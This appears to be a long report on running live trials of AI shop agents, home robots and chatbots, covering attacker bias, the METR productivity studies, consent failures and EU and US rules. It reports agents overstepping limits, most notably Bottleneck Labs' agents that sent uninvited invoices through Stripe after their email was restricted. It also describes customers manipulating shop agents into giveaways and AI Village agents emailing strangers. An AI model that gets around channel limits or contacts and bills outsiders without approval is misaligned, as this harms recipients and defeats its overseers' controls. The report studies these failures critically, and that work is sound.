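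In the ordinary shop, each customer has a 0.3% chance of being a successful attacker. With 500 customers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997^500, or about 78%. If a single success makes everything free for everyone, most such shops will eventually give away their stock. The reweighted figure of 0.3% would be badly misleading, even though it was calculated from correct numbers.

With 70 customers, the chance of at least one success is only 19%. This kind of failure is much more likely with more customers, so a trial in a small office makes the agent look safer than it would be in a large one.

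It makes more sense to report these failures as events, giving the number per month and the length and cost of each. The second version's $80 limit on orders restricts what the agent can buy but not what it can give away. Requiring a person to approve any change to all prices at once would have blocked both of the newsroom's giveaways, unless that person was a colleague who found them funny.

A customer's influence on an agent can also affect later customers. One customer persuaded an Andon Labs agent to put trust scores in every message, and the agent was still including them when other people came to haggle. An ordinary customer who gets a strange answer may be seeing the result of someone else's attack, so sorting failures by whether the user was an attacker would wrongly attribute that one to ordinary use.

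### Finding the trolls

Developers faced a version of this problem before AI agents ran shops. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay became notorious after users deliberately taught it to behave badly. Meta later wanted its chatbots to learn from the public without learning from such users. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of separating "helpers" from "trolls".

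One study simulated users labelling messages as safe or unsafe, mixing honest users with trolls who gave false labels. A model trained on this data then had to recognise unsafe messages. One way of filtering the data was to check each message separately and drop it if its label differed from the prediction of a model trained on the rest. Another was to check all of a user's labels first, drop the user if too many seemed wrong, and then check the remaining messages one by one.

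The table shows how often the trained model made mistakes. "Flippers" give the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslighters", as Ju and colleagues call them, send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and always label them safe.

| Filter | Honest users only | Half are flippers | Half are gaslighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
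| Drop suspicious users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging people by everything they had written worked better than judging single messages, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. The same was true of real conversations with BlenderBot 3, the chatbot Meta released to the American public. Paid reviewers rated 31% of the users' messages as poor, but a message could be rated poor just for being off topic or making no sense, so this figure doesn't measure trolling. The reviewers found 42% of the poor messages, or 13% of all messages, rude or inappropriate.

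For the gaslighters, both filters produced worse results than using no filter. That is a bad sign for trials of shop agents, because the newsroom's best attackers were also subtle. Barry cited a compliance rule and Long wrote board minutes, and a filter that looks for rude or unsafe language would probably have classed both as ordinary office business. A modern language model that reads a user's whole history should do much better, but it would be sensible to have people check a sample of its decisions.

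Ju and colleagues at Meta wanted to discard trolls' false labels, which makes sense for training. In a trial, however, the attacks are evidence, so an evaluator should keep them in the results under their own heading. Deleting every strange conversation would also remove those of confused customers, who write odd messages without meaning any harm. A shop agent has to be able to serve these customers too.

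### Enthusiasts and polite participants

Most distortions in live-in pilots are subtler than a deliberate attack. People who volunteer to live with a robot probably like robots more than their neighbours do, and some visitors to Andon Market came because they were curious about an AI shopkeeper. A trial of volunteers is much better at showing what goes wrong with a machine than how many people would want one, since a gripper that can't hold a glasses case fails for enthusiasts too.

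Politeness affects what people tell researchers, as it seems to have done in the first Hobbit trial and in the Roomba homes. Polite participants raise questionnaire scores, but this doesn't cancel out the effect of attackers, who distort different measures by increasing losses and the number of broken rules. A trial with many of both could record frequent failures even though most participants say they like the system.

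Having someone unconnected with the project do the interviews would help. Researchers could also offer participants a choice with a cost, such as keeping the robot or taking its value in cash at the end. People who only wanted to be nice to the researchers would probably take the cash.

Participants' reports can also be wrong for reasons other than politeness. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.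 Many pilots ask users how much an AI system helps them, and here that method would have shown a speedup when AI had slowed the programmers down.

Becker and colleagues discuss selection problems in their own trial. People who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. Some participants also said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, though they slowed down by about as much as those who used it normally. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant accepts that the result should make people like them less confident that AI speeds them up, but warns against applying it beyond the kinds of task and early-2025 models studied.

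### Programmers who won't work without AI

The selection problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment. From August 2025 it recruited ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

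More programmers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also dropped to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the programmer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

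Some of the bias arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Programmers also often did something else while an AI agent worked, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken.

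Enthusiasm can therefore bias results in either direction. Enthusiasts sign up for trials in which everyone gets the AI and make it look popular, but when a trial takes the AI away half of the time, the keenest users stay out and it looks less useful. The second problem will probably grow in other fields as people come to depend on AI. In clinics, for example, a doctor who is used to a system may not agree to work without it for a comparison.

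METR is considering several changes, and each has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the condition without AI, but they can't measure slow changes in how people work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding any, but it would turn the study into a laboratory evaluation. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would make joining even less attractive to someone who hates working without AI.

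Researchers using any of these designs could easily ask participants to list the tasks they kept back and guess how long each would take with and without AI. The guesses would be unreliable, given how wrong the first group was, but the length of the list would at least show how much of the work the trial was missing.

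## Consent and harm in live-in trials

METR's programmers could decline to join a trial they disliked. Declining protects only people who are asked to take part and understand what they would be agreeing to.

### Photographs from the test homes

In 2020, iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, collected pictures from test versions of a robot vacuum with a front-facing camera. Workers in Venezuela, hired to label objects in the pictures, shared at least 15 of them online, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared on Facebook* (2022) reports the workers posted the pictures in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

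iRobot's chief executive replied that the pictures came from employees and paid data collectors, not customers, and that all of them had signed consent agreements. For MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), nearly a dozen participants in iRobot's data collection came forward, and several shared their paperwork. The main agreement ran to about 1,300 words. Testers accepted that iRobot could use their video and images for "machine learning and object detection", and the company promised to vet its contractors and bind them to confidentiality. According to iRobot, the agreement also encouraged people to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children.

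None of the agreements that testers shared said that other people would look at the pictures. Someone who works in AI might guess this, because a model learns to recognise a sofa from pictures in which a person has marked the sofa. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, understood this and thought iRobot had explained the data collection responsibly. Others assumed that staff would look at a recording only after a fault. iRobot says that tests meant for labelling had their own terms, but would not show the journalists its agreements.

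Better wording on the consent form would have fixed only part of the problem, because iRobot passed the pictures to Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose workers could see people's faces and copy what was on their screens. The IT worker said that his consent didn't excuse a system that let a contractor export the data. Blurring faces and bodies before the pictures left iRobot would have protected even testers who never read the form.

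iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and says it notified the people in the 15 images. It didn't answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would tell the other participants, and those who came forward had heard nothing.

### Emails and invoices to strangers

Unlike the Roomba testers, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, had not signed anything. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed him to thank him for his life's work. He replied publicly, with a lot of swearing, and objected to the resources that AI companies use and to having their machines thank him for striving for simpler software.

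The email to Rob Pike came from AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage that gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the raw record of a code change and emailed him 15 minutes after thanking Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. The email ended with a notice that conversations with the agent were public by default, so Pike risked publication if he replied to complain.

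A month earlier, the organisers had already reported that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails, most of them containing errors, to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so presumably fewer emails arrived. Willison argues that errors were to be expected and that the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without anyone reviewing the messages.

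Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents need email because the project tests them on real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time but accepted that the team should probably have acted sooner. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email and added this to their standing instructions. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents then started designing an opt-in service.

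Binksmith is right that one unwanted thank-you note does little damage. Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour business test in 2026 was worse because strangers received demands for money. Its seven agents sent 2,797 emails. After one email service and then another restricted Qwen 3.8, it switched to Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices on a seller's behalf, and sent 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 also sent invoices after reaching its email limit, though these totaled only $81. One job seeker reported receiving Grok's ads about three times a day.

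Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's run when complaints arrived and voided every invoice. But it had already seen what it calls "fairly destructive behavior" in an earlier test, and still told the agents only to make as much money as they could. It was useful to learn that an agent may respond to a limit on one channel by looking for another, but the company could have learned this by sending the emails and invoices to accounts it controlled.

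### Why one signature is weak

Participants who sign a consent form at the start of a trial agree to the system as it is that day, but the system may change later. In the IIHS and MIT trial, the dealers who serviced the Volvos updated the software without the researchers asking, and every Hobbit robot became more companionable on day 11 of its trial. Neither change seems to have hurt anyone. But if an update lets a robot recognise faces or an agent spend money, participants haven't consented to that new capability.

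A consent form also covers only the person who signs it. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's form left one person to consent for everyone in the home. Visitors, such as grandchildren, have not consented either, and the women who lived with Hobbit particularly liked showing it to guests. iRobot's advice to keep children out of the way is hard to follow for three months in a home where children live.

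Employees can sign a consent form without feeling free to refuse. iRobot's collectors included its own staff, and Anthropic recruited 69 employees for *Project Deal*, in which AI agents traded people's belongings, and gave each a $100 budget. Nothing suggests that anyone was pressured to take part in the trading, but it's harder to turn down an employer who wants a camera in your bathroom, particularly if your manager will know. At Andon Market, where the AI manager watches the staff through cameras, an employee who objects may have to find another job. A company can reduce the pressure by having an outsider recruit participants and keep their names from managers, though this is difficult in a firm of ten people.

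Someone with dementia may understand a trial when it begins and no longer understand it by the end. The 32-week study of the Kabochan companion robot was long enough for this to happen. The ability to consent also depends on the decision. A resident may be able to say whether she wants the robot in her room this afternoon but unable to weigh what a company might do with a year of recordings.

Researchers can ask participants early on what they would want if they became unable to decide, and name a relative to consult. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act also requires researchers to withdraw participants who lack capacity if they show in any way that they want to leave. Turning away from the robot every morning might be such a sign, so staff need to know to report it. Leaving out everyone with dementia would be simpler, but researchers would then learn little about the people many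 care robots are meant for.

### Protections and their costs

It is reasonable for researchers to renew consent only when they change what the system records, who can see the recordings, or what the system can do without permission. Smaller updates could go in a monthly note. Renewing consent after every change could mean sending a form every week, and people would stop reading them. Each form also reminds people that someone is studying them, which can strengthen the observation effect.

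Limits on recording would have protected the Roomba testers most. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend processing data on the device, blurring images when detail isn't needed, storing summaries instead of raw data, and deleting data promptly. They also want visible signs of what a robot is sensing and a way to mute it, which would help visitors too. If a remote operator can see through the robot's camera, the signs should show that.

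These limits mean that some evidence is lost. Michaelis and colleagues found from video that children brushed off comments they later praised in interviews. A summary would probably have missed this, because it contains only what its designers thought to include. The robot could keep the last ten minutes of recording on its own storage and overwrite them unless the participant agrees to release them after a fault. This would work well for sudden faults, such as dropping a cup, but not for gradual changes in how people treat the robot.

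For agents, the obvious protection is to have a person approve anything they send to outsiders. At one minute per message, checking AI Village's 300 emails would have taken five hours over two weeks. Checking the 2,797 emails in the 72-hour Bottleneck test would have taken 47 hours, so the test would have needed several reviewers or a cap on messages. Checking only the 50 invoices would have taken less than an hour.

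A trial that requires approval before an agent contacts outsiders still yields evidence, because a blocked email shows what the agent tried to do. The trial loses the recipient's reaction and whatever the agent would have done next. The check has to cover every way the agent can affect outsiders, including payments, web forms and public posts. Willison first thought that AI Village should disable the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with an unrestricted computer could open a free account elsewhere.

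Researchers should separate payment for testers' time from compensation for harm. iRobot's testers received gift cards worth between $30 and $120, while bystanders received none. One tester got $30 for three months of daily recording, or about 33 cents a day. Betabound, which recruited some of the testers, doesn't pay in cash, saying that paid feedback may not be honest. Large payments can also persuade people who badly need the money to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Payment for time can therefore be modest, but compensation for harm should depend on the damage and be open to bystanders.

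### What European law requires

The EU now has rules written for tests like these. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The company running the test has to meet these conditions, among others:

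- It must send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out.
- The test may last no more than six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
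- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- After a serious incident, the company must report it and reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

The company is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires that participants be given certain information before they consent, including the test's purpose, its expected length, any inconvenience, their right to leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They must also get a dated copy of their consent record. The article doesn't specifically require the company to say who will look at recordings, which iRobot's forms left out. However, the EU's data protection law requires companies to tell people who will receive their data.

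Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but not real-world tests. Companies therefore can't avoid these rules by describing a trial as research.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, widened Article 60. The article originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement. It now also covers high-risk AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, although existing rules on testing those products still apply.

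The amendments to the EU AI Act treat machinery differently, which matters for home robots. *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery and certain other products. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework, with an agreed testing plan and most of Article 60's protections, including consent. The framework doesn't have to require that decisions be reversible, perhaps because an injury from a robot arm can't be undone.

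The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the Act seems to require more of a company that tests such a system than of one that starts selling it.

Companies can also test under a regulator's supervision in what the EU AI Act calls a sandbox. Every member state must have access to one by 2 August 2027. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes in November, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind them. For tests in a sandbox, *Article 76* lets the authority waive both the time limit and the specific duty to protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Waiving the time limit makes sense because some failures take a long time to appear, but it is hard to see why a trial in a care home would need the second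 waiver.

Article 60 would probably not have prevented either of the harms described at the start, because a vacuum cleaner's object recognition and an agent that sends thank-you notes are unlikely to count as high-risk. Even in a high-risk test, consent is required only from "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate, and Pike didn't participate. Data protection law gives bystanders some rights over their personal information, but nobody has to ask for their consent before the test begins.

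### American rules and clinical guidance

In the United States, whether federal rules protect participants in a study depends mostly on who funds it. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, applies when a participating federal agency conducts or funds research on people. A review board must approve most of these studies, and researchers must tell participants about foreseeable risks. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for clinical studies of medical devices, including some software, whoever funds them. Many universities also send privately funded studies to their review boards.

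A company that pays for its own trial of a vacuum cleaner or an AI shopkeeper usually falls outside both sets of rules. The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, and a company can say it is only improving a product. A camera in a bathroom could therefore need a review board's approval if a university installed it with a federal grant, but not if the manufacturer installed it.

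Private companies could copy two ideas from the Common Rule. Where appropriate, a consent form should promise to tell participants about new findings that might make them want to leave, and it should explain how to withdraw in an orderly way. iRobot's silence towards its other testers would have been hard to reconcile with that promise.

DECIDE-AI is a 2022 reporting guideline for small, early trials of clinical AI advice with real patients. Its 17 AI-specific and ten general reporting items include changes to the system during the study, errors and malfunctions, and how clinicians used the advice. It covers only what researchers write afterwards, so it can't stop a dangerous trial or make anyone ask for consent. The item on system changes would also suit trials outside medicine.

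### When to stop a trial

Researchers should decide before a trial begins how much harm would end it, because once it is running they will have reasons to continue. Suppose a team testing a home robot sets a limit of one serious harm per 1,000 unit-days. If it places one robot in each of 20 homes for 28 days, or 560 unit-days, it should expect 0.56 serious harms at that limit.

If harms occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing three or more:

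P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.56) × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56²/2) ≈ 1.9%

The three terms in the brackets stand for zero, one and two harms. Three harms would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than the team can tolerate. The table shows how often the team would stop under three possible rules.

| Rule | True rate of 1 per 1,000 (tolerable) | True rate of 5 per 1,000 | True rate of 10 per 1,000 |
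|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first harm | 43% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Stop at the second | 11% | 77% | 98% |
| Stop at the third | 2% | 53% | 92% |

A team that waits for the third harm before stopping a trial will rarely stop one with an acceptably safe robot. But a trial of a robot five times as dangerous as the team can tolerate still has a 47% chance of running to the end. The rule also lets three people get hurt before the trial stops, which is a lot of harm to accept to avoid a false alarm.

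The timing of harms also matters. With a tolerable robot, the team should expect only 0.14 harms in the first week, so two would happen by chance about 0.9% of the time. That makes them stronger evidence against the robot than three harms over the whole month. If the team also stops for two harms in the first week, the chance of stopping a tolerable robot rises only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

A better approach is to pause after the first serious harm and find out why it happened. If the robot rolled into someone because it can't see dark trousers, every home where people wear them is at risk, and there is no need to wait for more harms to count. A 43% chance of an unnecessary pause is acceptable when the pause lasts only a few days. Ending the trial for good is a bigger decision, since it throws away the evidence so far and takes the robot from people who may like it.

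The objection to pausing every time is that some harms would have happened anyway. If a third of people of the participants' age fall in a given year, about 40% of 28-day trials with 20 participants will include a fall, even with no robot in the house. Someone other than the robot's builder should judge whether the robot was involved. Large medical trials use an independent committee for this, and a small robot trial could use one outside doctor and one outside engineer.

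A trial with no serious harms wouldn't show that the robot is safe enough. By the rule of three, 560 unit-days without a serious harm rule out only rates above about 5.4 per 1,000 unit-days, more than five times what the team can tolerate. To rule out rates above the tolerable level, the trial would need at least 3,000 unit-days without a serious harm, or about 107 homes for 28 days.

Unit-days are the wrong measure for agents that contact outsiders. Bottleneck's seven agents ran for three days, or 21 unit-days, and sent an average of 133 emails per unit-day. A limit on complaints would have been more useful, such as pausing all outgoing messages after the first complaint. The first uninvited invoice should have been enough to stop the run. Both rules require a contact address that somebody reads, so that strangers can complain without first having to find the experimenters.

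### Ending a trial

The end of a trial may be the most harmful part for someone who has come to depend on the system. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week. Participants should know the final date from the start and get a reminder well before it. If the system is a companion chatbot, researchers could also offer them the option of talking less often over the last two weeks, a copy of their conversations, and the phone number of a person to call.

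Such a gradual ending would distort the results, because nobody could tell whether people talked less out of boredom or because the researchers had asked them to. Taking the main measurements before the tapering starts solves this, though it makes the study longer. Researchers should then contact participants again after a few weeks. The Hobbit team gave its last questionnaire a week after the robot had left, but that may be too soon to tell whether somebody misses it.

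Letting participants keep the system after a trial may be kinder than taking it back, but some systems need continuing support or funding. iRobot did not let its testers keep their robot vacuums, although this works well for a vacuum once the research recording is switched off. Hobbit could not have stayed in people's homes because engineers had to recalibrate it after every restart, and a chatbot costs money for as long as it runs. A company that can't promise to maintain the system should tell participants before they become attached to it.

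A business agent also leaves behind unpaid suppliers, subscriptions that keep renewing, customers waiting for goods, and employees who are owed notice. Someone has to take over its inbox and settle these obligations, because switching off the agent doesn't cancel its orders.

The use of participants' data can be the hardest part of a trial to end. Under Article 60, people who withdraw can ask for their personal data to be deleted, but withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done with it. A company can delete a video from its own servers, and perhaps from a contractor's, but it can't retrieve a screenshot that a stranger has already posted in a private group.
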